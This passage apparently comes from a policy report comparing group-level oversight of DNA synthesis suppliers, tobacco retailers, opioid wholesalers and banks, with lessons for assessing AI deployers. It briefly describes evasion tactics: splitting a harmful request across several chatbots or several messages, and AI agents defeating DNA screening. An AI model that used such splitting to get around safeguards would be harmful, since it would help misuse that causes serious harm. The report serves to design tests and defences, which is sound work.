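- In realistic red-team tests, 90% of companies correctly identify dangerous sequences.

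The 80% figure is based partly on the model of partial coverage described earlier, but other figures would also be consistent with that model. 80% is a reasonable compromise between ambition and feasibility. IFP doesn't explain why it chose 90% for the tests.

Much of the 80% condition is also redundant if 90% of all companies detect dangerous sequences, because at least 90% must then be screening orders. The essay's 90% may instead refer only to companies that screen. If 80% of companies screen, 72% of the industry would detect dangerous sequences, or 144 of about 200 companies. An attacker would then have 56 others to choose from, compared with 20 if the 90% refers to all companies.

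A company can also meet the detection condition and still supply the attacker. Several consortium members recognised the influenza sequences in 2023 and shipped them. Under a stricter test, a company would succeed only if it withheld the order until it had good evidence of a legitimate use. The tester would also have to set a pass mark, because it is unclear whether a company that catches nine out of ten dangerous sequences "correctly identifies" them.

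The condition on legitimate access has no numerical threshold, but IFP's figures could be used to set one. IFP cites a study in which a customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. If every order needed a new check, the human reviewer would add 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%. A regulator could set limits on both the added cost and the delay.

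The second condition is harder to reconcile with how governments enforce screening. Under a 2024 US framework, scientists with federal grants had to buy from companies that declared they screened. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* links to a list of those companies so that scientists can find them. IFP opposes this kind of public list, although an attacker can't be certain that an unlisted company doesn't screen. The problem shrinks as laws cover more companies, because fewer are left that don't screen.

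All four conditions describe safeguards rather than a level of risk. IFP accepts that some risk would remain even at 80% or 90% coverage. To work out how much, an assessor would need to know how many people try to buy dangerous DNA and how many of them could use it. IFP knows of no case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so these numbers can't be estimated from past attacks. The conditions are a sensible standard for the industry to aim for, but meeting them wouldn't prove that the remaining risk is acceptable.

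The standard may also be out of date before 2030. In November, three Sentinel Bio staff repeated the four conditions in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026). They also say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because scientists have become better at building genes from shorter pieces, and warn that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods. IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA. If that means 1,000 companies, 80% coverage requires 800 of them to screen instead of 160. None of the conditions requires companies to compare orders with one another, although that becomes more important as the pieces get shorter and each one reveals less.

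### What does the law require?

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the new rules. They take full effect in October 2027 and will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

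The greatest improvement is in testing. Companies could previously vouch for themselves, but now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, will verify the screening software and run red-team tests against both the software and the suppliers. NIST may not be able to do all this, because its duties depend on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy as doubting that the money will come.

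Records that each company keeps separately will help investigators more than they help a company deciding whether to ship. After an attack, investigators could combine several suppliers' records to reconstruct an order that was split among them. The duty to report flagged orders might reveal the split sooner, but only if at least some of the pieces are flagged.

The policy doesn't cover purchases by people without federal funding. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but one with no federally funded customers has little reason to start screening.

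The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would cover much more of the market. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 29 January 2026, and it would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, an unofficial summary, lists an assessment of each company with audits, support for detecting split orders without exposing customers' data, and civil penalties of up to $750,000 for organisations. As written, the bill comes closer than the other American measures to testing the companies as a group, because it covers the connections between orders as well as each company's performance.

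The bill has influential supporters. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking Congress to require screening and order records. Two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. But in mid-November the bill and a House bill were still pending. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term.

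The European Union and the United Kingdom are also moving towards compulsory screening. IFP describes the EU's Biotech Act as largely deregulatory but says it includes screening as a core security measure. It also says the UK made mandatory screening a priority in 2025. Requiring screening alone would increase coverage but wouldn't show how well the screening works, so the rules' value will depend largely on whether they also include independent tests and some way of connecting orders.

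Some evidence suggests that a law can change companies' behaviour, even abroad. France regulates certain pieces of DNA from dangerous agents. Edison and colleagues report that after this became widely known in 2024, many companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including free ones they had earlier declined. IFP spoke to a German supplier that began using better software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) therefore expects access to the US market to spread screening without a treaty.

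Such incentives affect only companies that want those customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that buyers could order from more permissive countries if only the United States required screening, and it proposes adding screening to the agenda for US–China talks on AI.

### How much of this applies to AI?

An assessor of AI deployers could copy the basic design of the MIT test, in which researchers posed as an ordinary customer, approached many suppliers and judged what they had obtained in total. Asking each company only for the complete virus would have missed the problem. An AI test could likewise divide a harmful task among several deployers and grade the combined result. It would also be worth returning to deployers after a warning, since the return visit to eight companies showed that a warning had changed little.

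AI deployers also need separate scores for detecting a dangerous request and for acting on that detection. A chatbot company's filter might flag a conversation while the chatbot keeps answering, just as a DNA company might recognise a dangerous sequence and still ship it.

A DNA company ships a physical product, so it has time to ask questions before sending an order, while a chatbot company's staff can't investigate every suspicious user before the answer appears. However, a chatbot company can often tell from a user's messages what they are trying to do. A DNA company may have little more than a sequence and a name.

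Screening software can also compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. IFP says that about 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause human disease, and that only a small fraction of them threaten public health, agriculture or national security. A consortium of companies and scientists has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. AI deployers have no comparable list, because the same question about the lethal dose of a medicine may come from a nurse or a poisoner. However, Gammack warns that comparing DNA orders with known pathogens becomes less reliable as AI designs sequences unlike any in nature.

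The small number of suppliers is another advantage. According to IFP, the United States, China and the EU have about 70% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, so three sets of rules could cover most of the industry. No comparable rules could cover every computer on which someone runs an open-weight model.

Benchtop synthesisers pose a similar problem for DNA, since a laboratory that owns one no longer has to order DNA from a company. The new US policy requires that these machines run only jobs authorised by verified screening software. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it. Manufacturers may still have some control over the old machines, which often run on chemicals that only the manufacturer sells, whereas someone who has downloaded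 an AI model needs no further supplies from its developer.

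## How are tobacco retailers and drug wholesalers judged as a group?

A teenager who wants cigarettes needs only one shop that will sell to him, so a few careless shops can undo much of the others' work. A pharmacy that wants far more opioid painkillers than its patients need can split its order among several wholesalers, so that no single order looks strange even though the total may be enormous. American authorities therefore send underage buyers to a random sample of shops and add up opioid sales across wholesalers.

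### A test for states, taken in shops

SAMHSA, the federal agency for addiction and mental health services, administers the Synar Amendment, a 1992 law against selling tobacco to minors. SAMHSA's *About the Synar Amendment and Program* explains that each state must enforce the age limit, inspect a random sample of outlets every year without warning, and report the results. A state that fails can lose part of its federal grant for preventing and treating addiction.

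In an inspection, an underage buyer goes into a shop and tries to buy tobacco. Researchers introduced this method in 1987 to measure how easily minors could get tobacco from shops (National Cancer Institute, 2020). It is valuable because it measures what the shop does, regardless of its written policy or staff training.

Each state samples tobacco outlets from a list. Under SAMHSA's *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program*, the list must include at least 80% of the state's tobacco outlets, and the state must check the list's completeness in a separate study. Inspectors must complete at least 90% of the sample. The state then weights the results so that the types of outlet it sampled more heavily don't skew the estimate. The weighted results give the retailer violation rate, which is the share of outlets accessible to underage buyers that sell to them. SAMHSA's *Synar Guidance on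 Tobacco Regulation* keeps the ceiling for this rate at 20%.

The missing fifth of outlets could change the result a great deal. If 10% of listed shops and 50% of unlisted ones sell to minors, the true rate is 18%, but the survey result is 10%. Unlisted shops seem less likely to ask for identification, since they operate without a licence, though they may be no worse than the rest.

Sampling error is the other source of uncertainty. SAMHSA requires the sample to meet a set level of precision, which North Carolina Health News reports as a margin of three percentage points. A simple random sample of about 480 shops would be enough for a one-sided 95% confidence interval if the true rate were near 20%.

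The margin raises a state's limit above the 20% ceiling, so a state fails only if its survey gives strong evidence that the true rate is above 20%. The California Department of Public Health reported a violation rate of 21.9% for 2023, and the state passed because its margin of 1.97 points raised its limit to 21.97%. A regulator more concerned about passing a bad group than failing a good one would subtract the margin instead, and California would have needed a rate of 18.03% or less.

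The survey is used to judge the state, not individual shops. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025* describes its survey as "not an enforcement activity". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs separate checks on shops, also with underage buyers. According to *Evaluation of neighborhood deprivation and store characteristics*, the FDA's contracts don't require a statistically representative sample, so the results describe only the shops that inspectors visited and can't be read as a statewide rate.

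It makes sense to hold the state responsible because, unlike a shop, it can license retailers, pay for inspections and fine those who sell. But the penalty is awkward because a state can lose money for treating and preventing addiction over what shop assistants do. A state used to risk up to 40% of this grant, and a law passed in December 2019 reduced that to 10%, which was about $5.4 million for North Carolina. A failing state can now keep the money if it submits a plan within 90 days to bring the rate down to 20% and pays for the work with its own money.

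### From 40% to about 10%, and up again

The first results were poor, with a national average violation rate of 40.1% for 1997, weighted by state population, according to SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*. Rees's *Synar Report* (2008) puts the rate at 10.5% for 2007. The rate reached its lowest point, 8.5%, in 2011, and SAMHSA's latest national average is 9.6%, for 2018.

Few states failed in the later years. SAMHSA News reports that Kansas missed its target in 2005. According to SAMHSA's *Synar Program Annual Reports*, the government didn't find another state out of compliance until 2014.

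Newer state figures are mostly worse. *Wisconsin Underage Tobacco and Vape Sales Decreased in 2024* (Wisconsin Department of Health Services, 2025) gives rates of 5.5% for 2019, 14.1% for 2021 and 11.8% for 2024. North Dakota's rate rose from 5.7% in 2020 to 15.0% in 2021 and was 16.8% in 2024. *Nevada's Annual Synar Report for FFY 2025* (Nevada Division of Public and Behavioral Health) reports 12.8%. North Carolina's rate in 2023 was 21.9%, the same as California's.

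Much of this rise may come from a change in what counts as a violation. The December 2019 law also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21, so selling to a 19-year-old immediately became a violation. *Wisconsin Underage Tobacco, Vape Sales Rise in 2023* (2023) reports that state officials linked Wisconsin's increase to confusion between the federal and state age limits. For three years, while states adapted, SAMHSA waived penalties for violation rates above 20%.

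The buyers' ages also vary from place to place. *Strengthening Tobacco 21 implementation and enforcement to reduce tobacco-related health disparities* describes focus groups in which one participant said a local officer had used a 15-year-old for compliance checks, while others had switched to buyers aged 18 to 20. Most shop assistants would find it much easier to refuse the 15-year-old. If two states' Synar surveys differed in this way, the 20% ceiling would be harder to meet in the state with older buyers.

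Some changes are hard to explain. North Dakota's rate fell from 17.8% in 2015 to 3.4% in 2016, then rose to 7.7% in 2017. Its shops may have improved that much between 2015 and 2016, but one state's result for one year is weak evidence of a trend.

### What does a 10% violation rate mean to a teenager?

A violation rate is the chance that a minor can buy tobacco in a single attempt at a randomly chosen shop. If 10% of shops sell to minors and the attempts are independent, a minor who tries seven shops has a $1-0.9^7$, or about 52%, chance of buying tobacco at least once. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

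| Share of shops that sell | Chance of success within seven shops | Shops needed for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40.1% (the 1997 average) | 97% | 2 |
| 20% (the ceiling) | 79% | 4 |
| 10% | 52% | 7 |
| 5% | 30% | 14 |
| 1% | 7% | 69 |

In a state that just meets the ceiling on illegal sales, most teenagers willing to spend an afternoon looking could still find a shop that would sell them tobacco. The progress since 1997 was real, because they have to look for longer. But saying that nine in ten shops obey the law sounds much more reassuring than saying that a teenager who tries seven shops has about an even chance of buying tobacco.

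These figures assume that the teenager knows nothing about the shops. In California, 40.5% of tobacco shops sold to underage buyers, compared with 6.7% of pharmacies and drug stores. A teenager therefore had a better chance of buying tobacco from one visit to a tobacco shop than from visits to seven pharmacies, which gave a 38% chance of at least one sale. His chances also depend on where he lives. *Using place-based characteristics to inform FDA tobacco sales inspections* predicted violations by zip code from past inspections and local conditions. In 2019, the tenth of zip codes with the highest predicted risk had a violation rate of 24.9%, compared with 7.6% in the lowest tenth.

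The teenager can also learn. A rate of 10% could mean that one shop in ten always sells to minors, or that every shop sells to them one time in ten. Suppose he wants to buy 100 packs in a year. In the first case he needs about ten visits to find a shop that sells, then goes back to it 99 times, or 109 visits in all. In the second he needs about 1,000. Both towns get the same violation rate from a survey that visits each shop once, though one makes smoking far easier than the other. (He may also tell his friends about the shop, and then they don't need to search.)

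To tell these cases apart, inspectors would have to visit the same shops repeatedly. Hrywna, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Retailer Compliance With Tobacco 21 in New Jersey, 2019-2020*, write that the usual checks have limited validity and recommend repeated visits that mimic real purchases. CSP Daily News describes a study with repeated visits, in which buyers aged 18 to 20 made 2,663 attempts at 70 New Jersey shops, an average of 38 per shop, and succeeded 49.5% of the time.

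That is about five times the last national average. The comparison isn't fair, because these buyers were older than many of those in official checks and all the shops were within 25 miles of one city. *Identification Checks and Underage Sales of Tobacco Products in New Jersey, 2019-2022* acknowledges that its results may not apply elsewhere. Still, such a large gap suggests that the testing method can affect the rate as much as the shops do.

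The New Jersey results are also encouraging about electronic ID scanning. Rutgers' *In New Jersey, Tobacco Sales to Underage Buyers Continue Despite Federal Legislation* reports that shops scanned identification in 22.3% of attempts, and sold in only 3.2% of those cases. The shops that scanned may have been more careful anyway, but most of the illegal sales seem to happen because shops don't check identification, or don't check it properly.

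### Did young people smoke less?

In a controlled study published in 1997, researchers followed six Massachusetts communities for two years to see whether enforcing the law reduced smoking. Three communities enforced it, and three similar ones didn't. Every six months, minors working for the researchers tried to buy tobacco from every retailer. The researchers also ran three annual surveys asking school students about smoking and how easily they could buy tobacco, and received 22,021 responses in all.

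At the start, 68% of the 487 retailers sold to minors. By the end, 82% of retailers in the communities with enforcement obeyed the law, compared with 45% in the others. But the students reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco, and they smoked as much as before. The two groups of communities did not differ on either point.

This is less surprising given that young people can try more than one shop. With 18% of shops still selling, someone who tried six had a 70% chance of success, about the same as at a single shop before the study. He could also go back to a shop where the staff knew him, drive to the next town or ask an older friend. The researchers concluded that test purchases don't reflect young people's own reports of access, and warned that the new 20% federal goal might not reduce smoking.

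Later research was more encouraging. SAMHSA's page on the programme's success cites a 2009 study by Joseph DiFranza and colleagues, who examined the relationship between retailers' compliance and young people's smoking from 1997 to 2003. After they accounted for prices, media campaigns and smoking restrictions, each 1% increase in compliance was associated with 2% lower odds of daily smoking. If 1% means one percentage point and the relationship holds over a wide range, a 20-point increase in compliance would correspond to odds about a third lower.

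The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015) describes another favourable case. A rule change in 2000 required retailers to make and carry out a plan to prevent underage sales. Experimental smoking then fell significantly among 14- and 16-year-olds, and daily smoking fell later.

These findings may be compatible with the Massachusetts study. If only three communities enforce the law, teenagers can buy cigarettes in a fourth, which is harder when the whole country enforces it. The study's two years may also have been too short for habits to change. But the Massachusetts researchers had a control group, whereas DiFranza and colleagues relied on statistical adjustment, so something they didn't measure could have made both shops more careful and smoking less popular. Enforcement probably reduces smoking if it is strict and widespread,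 but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The national figures can't settle the matter either. The share of students who smoked fell from 34.8% in 1995 to 6.0% in 2019, and SAMHSA credits its programme with part of that. Among smokers under 18, the share who usually bought their own cigarettes in a shop or petrol station fell from 38.7% in 1995 to 14% in 2011. Some of these buyers presumably quit smoking, while others found another source. In 2011, the other 86% usually got their cigarettes in ways that Synar inspections don't test. If an adult buys a packet and gives it to a 15-year-old, for example, the shop has done nothing wrong and an inspection won't detect it.

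### What would carry over to AI?

An assessor of AI deployers could adopt Synar's random sample, its unannounced test and its separate check of how complete the list is. The completeness check may be the most valuable because, as earlier examples showed, leaving weak deployers off the list can easily improve a group's score. Synar at least requires a state to estimate how many outlets its list has missed.

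Applying the 20% ceiling to severe AI misuse would be a mistake, because someone can try seven chatbots in minutes, while trying seven shops takes hours and some nerve. Cigarettes also do most of their damage through years of purchases, so making each purchase harder may reduce smoking even if every teenager can eventually find a shop, whereas someone who wants instructions for a weapon has to succeed only once. Synar's approach suits AI harms that grow with use, such as children spending hours on a chatbot meant for adults.

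A Synar estimate gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket with fifty times the sales. An AI assessor concerned about children would have to weight deployers by usage instead, because children mostly use well-known chatbots.

Just as an adult can buy cigarettes for a teenager, an AI company's customer can share his account with someone unsuitable or pass on the answers, even if the company carefully checks its customers' ages or professions. A test in which an unsuitable customer tries to sign up would not detect this.

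Synar also depends on every shop being in a state that can license and fine it. An AI website can serve users in all fifty states from abroad, so there may be no single government that could fairly lose money over its failures.

### Wholesalers who saw only their own sales

American drug wholesalers buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) expected each wholesaler to look for and report suspicious orders. It also collected sales data from all of them in a database called ARCOS. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Regulation enables better coordination of where opioids are going*, the DEA held each wholesaler responsible for monitoring its own orders but didn't share these data in a form that wholesalers could use.

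Suppose a pharmacy's patients need 10,000 opioid pills a month, and four wholesalers each let it order up to that many. The pharmacy orders 9,000 from each and receives 36,000. The surplus can be sold illegally, which officials call diversion. Every wholesaler's monitoring has worked as it should, since each order was under the limit, and stricter staff at any one of them wouldn't have noticed a problem.

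In the influenza DNA test, researchers also split an order between suppliers, but each piece of DNA was itself a warning sign. Each shipment from a drug wholesaler is ordinary medicine, and only the total quantity is wrong. Another difference is that the DEA had the total, although the companies filling the orders didn't. According to Mondaq, the agency faced "intense criticism" because it had always held data that would have helped the industry see how much a pharmacy was receiving.

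### Opening the DEA's totals

In February 2018 the DEA (2018) added a feature to ARCOS that gave drug companies more information about customers' purchases, to help them avoid oversupplying opioids. Congress then made data sharing compulsory through the SUPPORT Act, a wide-ranging opioid law that President Trump signed on 24 October (Congressional Research Service). The Act gave the DEA a year to begin publishing, every quarter, how many distributors supply each pharmacy or practitioner and the total quantity and type of opioids they deliver (Mondaq).

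The DEA launched the improved tool in February 2019 for more than 1,500 manufacturers and distributors (DEA, 2019). A distributor can look up a prospective customer and see how many other distributors supplied it and how much each one sold, but not their names, over the latest six months of available data. If the pharmacy in the example approached a fifth wholesaler, that wholesaler would see that four suppliers had sold it 216,000 pills in six months. The pharmacy's patients needed 60,000 in that time.

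In a passage quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells (2019), the DEA tells distributors that many suppliers with unusual sales may be a "red flag" and should prompt a conversation with the pharmacy. Keeping the suppliers anonymous seems sensible, because a distributor can see that too many pills were sold without knowing which competitor sold them, and its own customer relationships stay private.

The tool's data are always somewhat out of date, so a pharmacy that starts ordering from four wholesalers this month may look normal until the next update. Distributors also have to act on what they see. Each of the four could see the 36,000-pill total and reason that refusing to sell its own 9,000 would make little difference, since the pharmacy would buy them elsewhere. Some AI companies make the same marginal-risk argument about their competitors' models.

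Distributors had asked for access. In a statement printed in Chain Drug Review, John Gray, head of their trade association, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, welcomed the tool as an answer to a "persistent information gap". The association had an obvious interest in presenting the problem as one of missing data, but it was right that none of its members could have calculated the total alone. The association's *Fighting an Epidemic* adds that the 2018 Act created a central database of suspicious-order reports that provides information to the states, so a warning from one wholesaler can reach officials who deal with all of them.

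### The clearinghouse

The three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), later settled lawsuits over their part in the opioid crisis for up to $21 billion over 18 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, they must also maintain an independent clearinghouse until about April 2032. The clearinghouse must give all three distributors and state regulators aggregated data on where drugs are going and how often. The Kentucky attorney general's office expected it to eliminate "blind spots" in the distributors' own systems (Kentucky Health News, 2022).

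The National Opioid Settlement's *Clearinghouse RFP* (2022), the tender for a company to operate the clearinghouse, specifies that the distributors' order-management software must generate the data automatically. On a day without transactions, the software must send a "zero report", so that the operator can tell a holiday from a broken connection or a distributor that has stopped sending data. The operator must check the data and put them into a standard form so that it can add them up by pharmacy or region. It makes summaries available online to the distributors and the states.

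The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) treats each line of a purchasing document as a separate order but lets a distributor count several lines from the same drug family as one. Otherwise a pharmacy could hide a large order within a single document by dividing it among different strengths of the same drug. Similarly, if an AI company judges each message separately, a user could hide a harmful request by dividing it among several messages in one conversation.

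The clearinghouse's operator checks the quality of the distributors' data, and an independent monitor oversees the distributors, according to the Texas Attorney General. AmerisourceBergen told its customers in a letter that the sales department has no part in setting limits on orders. That rule was needed because missing data was not the only problem. The distributors also pay for the clearinghouse, which is reasonable after a settlement of this kind but makes the outside monitor more important.

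The clearinghouse's greatest weakness may be that it covers only three distributors. AmerisourceBergen, one of the three, says in *Understanding the ARCOS Data* (2019) that it and its two largest competitors controlled 85% of the market for prescription medicines, but that other companies shipped most of the opioids sold between 2006 and 2012. The company was defending its record, though the figures come from the DEA's database. If the shares are still similar, data from the three distributors alone would miss more than half of all opioid sales, and a pharmacy could again look normal by buying the rest of its opioids from other distributors. Under the tender, the operator is to help plan how to obtain industry-wide data. Six companies shipped 75% of the opioids, so adding a few more participants might close much of the gap.

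There seems to be no published evidence yet on whether the clearinghouse has reduced diversion. AmerisourceBergen expected the clearinghouse to be working about a year after the settlement took effect. Even a clear fall in suspicious orders would be hard to interpret, because people who can no longer get pills from a pharmacy may buy more dangerous drugs from a dealer. An assessor would have to count overdoses as well as suspicious orders to measure the harm.

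However, the settlement has reportedly had a harmful side effect. Under it, distributors limit each pharmacy's orders based on factors such as its past purchases and those of customers in similar regions. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes reports that these limits have made some pharmacies hesitant to order and dispense buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction. A likely reason is that when a pharmacy begins to serve a new addiction clinic, its orders rise well above its past purchases, and a distributor using a formula may mistake the increase for diversion.

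### What could AI companies learn from the pooled record?

For AI companies, a pooled total would be most useful for harms they can count, such as injuries from bad medical advice or accounts banned for fraud. The DEA's tool also suggests that companies could learn from one another without revealing everything. A company checking a customer needs to know how many others have banned that customer, and perhaps why, but it doesn't need the companies' names or the customer's conversations.

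A customer's total across suppliers is much easier to calculate in the drug trade than in AI, for two reasons. A pharmacy buys under a DEA registration, so sales by different wholesalers can be matched to the same customer. An AI user can open accounts with several companies under different email addresses, and nobody will connect the accounts unless the companies verify his identity. Pill orders can also be totaled by simple addition. Ten chemistry questions that are harmless individually may or may not amount to a plan for a poison, and a person or program would have to read them together to find out.

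Open-weight models are even harder to include in a shared record because, unlike a pharmacy, a user who has downloaded one never has to place another order. The record could show the download at most.

If AI companies shared warnings about users, they could also repeat the problem with buprenorphine. All of them might lock out a security researcher whose questions alarmed only one. At present, both researchers and criminals can try another company if one locks them out.

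## How are banks judged as a system?

A fraudster whose bank closes his account can apply to another bank. Banks can also fail as a group when no criminal is involved. In a panic, each bank or fund may protect itself by selling assets and lending less, and if they all do so at once, the panic gets worse. Authorities assess these two problems very differently.

### One assessment for a whole country

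The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses countries instead of banks. A government can pass laws, inspect banks and prosecute launderers, whereas a bank can do little about a client it has turned away. The Synar programme similarly holds states responsible for what their tobacco shops do.

FATF calls its assessment a mutual evaluation because experts from other countries carry it out. They assess technical compliance by checking whether the country has the laws and regulations that FATF's 40 Recommendations require, such as rules that make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. They assess effectiveness by judging how well the country achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", which include prosecuting launderers and confiscating criminals' money.

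The experts read the country's laws, then visit to interview officials and businesses. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* requires the country to show that its action is effective, so the government has to produce statistics and example cases. A country may therefore get a low rating because of poor records even if its police do good work, while one with good records can draw attention to the cases that went well.

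Rating laws and results separately prevents good laws from hiding poor results. Suppose a country meets the legal requirements of 36 of the 40 Recommendations (90%) but does well on only two of the 11 outcomes (18%). If the experts pooled all 51 items, the country would score 75%, which looks respectable despite the poor results.

After a poor evaluation, a country has to show FATF that it is fixing the problems. If the problems are serious, FATF can put the country on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, and in the worst cases it asks other countries to take countermeasures. IFP's objection to public lists of DNA companies applies here too, because the grey list may show criminals where to take their money. But the list also embarrasses the government, which has the power to fix the problems.

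FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024, under rules it had changed after conducting a review. According to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force publishes report on effectiveness*, the review found particular problems with investigating and prosecuting money laundering and with identifying companies' real owners. It also found that businesses outside finance were often unaware of the risks.

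*AMLi Guest Writer on the potential impact of FATF's revised methodology* (Dalip, 2022) explains that assessors now pay more attention to effectiveness and to each country's particular risks. They also assess financial institutions separately from other businesses that launderers use, such as casinos and estate agents, so careful banks can no longer make up for careless estate agents in a country's assessment. Their reports set deadlines for specific improvements. AML Intelligence reports that evaluations will take place every six years, compared with every ten in earlier rounds.

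### Can a country show results if nobody knows the total?

The most damaging criticism of these ratings is that nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so a fall in laundering can't serve as the measure of success. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, write that there are no credible estimates of the amount, worldwide or for single countries, or of most of the serious harms that the rules are meant to prevent.

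Suppose a country confiscates £50 million of criminal money one year and £100 million the next. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much money was laundered. If the amount laundered rose from £1 billion to £4 billion, the share that the country confiscated fell from 5% to 2.5%. The share would have doubled to 10% if laundering had stayed at £1 billion.

FATF's assessors could have done more with the information available. Levi and colleagues found that the assessors had made few efforts to collect qualitative data or to analyse any data seriously. Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, objects to FATF's use of the word "outcomes" for activities and their immediate products. A prosecution is something the authorities do, and the outcome that matters is whether there is less crime afterwards. He warns that countries may put their efforts into what FATF rates rather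 than into preventing crime and terrorism.

FATF agrees with its critics that laws alone are not enough. In its handout, it calls results more important, and its follow-up after an evaluation will now concentrate on them. This answers the complaint that countries can pass by copying the right laws, but neither this change nor more frequent evaluations supply the missing total.

Still, a very low level of activity can be informative. A country with a large financial industry and no prosecutions for money laundering is unlikely to be controlling laundering well. The ratings are probably better at identifying countries that do almost nothing than at ranking those that do a lot.

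They are also poorly suited to measuring displacement between countries. If strict enforcement in one country drives launderers to its neighbour, the first country's banks do launder less money, but the world total may be unchanged. One of the 11 outcomes concerns international cooperation, which may help investigators trace the money, but that outcome doesn't measure how much has moved.

AI companies' safeguards raise the same difficulty. A company that bans twice as many accounts for fraud may have become better at finding fraudsters, or may just have more of them. The grades for published safety frameworks described earlier measure something close to technical compliance. An assessor could add a separate grade for what a red team can get from the company's products. If the framework improved but the red team did just as well as before, readers could see this from the two grades but not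 from a combined score, which would rise. Neither grade would measure the total harm, though.

### Why can a sensible decision by each firm hurt all of them?

Andrew Crockett and Claudio Borio, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguished between supervising each bank and supervising the financial system. A supervisor of one bank asks whether it could survive a shock, such as a sharp fall in prices, and assumes that the bank's reaction won't affect the shock. A supervisor of the system also has to ask how the banks' reactions would change the shock.

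Suppose ten funds own the same kind of bond, and each plans to sell £100 million of it in an emergency. Other investors are ready to buy £500 million at close to the current price. Each fund's plan works if it is the only one selling, so each passes its own test. If all ten sell on the same day, they have £1 billion of bonds to sell but buyers for only half of that near the current price. The price falls, and any other fund that holds the bond loses money even if it sells nothing.

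Something close to this example happened to British pension funds in 2022. Many used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to hold UK government bonds, called gilts. When gilt prices fell sharply, the LDI funds had to give their lenders more collateral, so they sold gilts to raise it, and prices fell further. LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks, according to the Bank of England (2024). The whole market in long-dated gilts normally traded about £12 billion a day at the time.

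A traditional stress test examines how individual firms would cope with a crisis. It usually covers one type of firm, such as banks, and leaves out their dealings with other parts of the financial system. Central banks also have computer models of the system, but it is hard to model what people would do under pressure, so the Bank decided to ask them.

### The Bank of England's two rounds of questions

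The system-wide exploratory scenario ran from June 2023 to November 2024. The Bank says it was the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for more than 60% of trading in gilts. The Bank published their names but not their individual answers, and it did not grade the firms.

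Every firm received the same scenario, in which a geopolitical crisis causes two weeks of turmoil. During that time, a medium-sized hedge fund collapses and the UK's credit rating falls. The Bank supplied daily figures for about 40 market variables, such as interest rates and share prices. The firms started from their actual finances on 31 October 2023.

In the first round, funds and insurers worked out their losses day by day and explained how they would respond. Banks described what they would buy and whom they would lend to. The firms also estimated how much collateral they would have to pay one another. The Bank added up the answers, adjusted the totals for firms that hadn't taken part, and compared what each firm expected of the others with what the others said they would do.

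In the second round, the Bank and other regulators met the firms and told them where their expectations might be wrong. They also changed the scenario to reflect the firms' combined answers, which made borrowing more expensive for companies and loans secured on gilts harder to get. The firms could then change their plans.

#### Where the plans clashed

The most serious misunderstanding was about repo, a short-term loan that a firm secures by handing over bonds. More than half of the fund managers thought they could use additional repo to meet at least some urgent needs. But over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which none of the participating banks would have lent more.

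The banks had enough money to lend, but after the hedge fund's collapse they worried about which borrower might fail next, so it was prudent for each of them to refuse. In this scenario the mistake did little damage, because the funds generally had enough cash or bonds to manage without the loans. In a crisis that had used up these reserves, the funds might have had to sell bonds quickly.

The firms also disagreed about the deposits that clearing houses require. A clearing house stands between a buyer and a seller and takes a deposit in case one of them can't pay. Banks and other firms that deal directly with clearing houses expected much larger increases in these deposits than the clearing houses did, with a median estimate nine times as high.

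The firms had based their estimates on how much deposits rose in recent crises. But the clearing houses had already included those crises in their calculations, so a similar shock would raise deposits much less. Preparing for too large a payment is safer than preparing for too small a one, but the Bank warns that relying on past crises could lead firms to expect too little next time.

Firms predicted one another's actions well where the rules were simple or they had agreed in advance what to do. For example, pension schemes often have contracts that specify how they will provide money to their LDI funds in an emergency.

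#### How new reserves led to more selling

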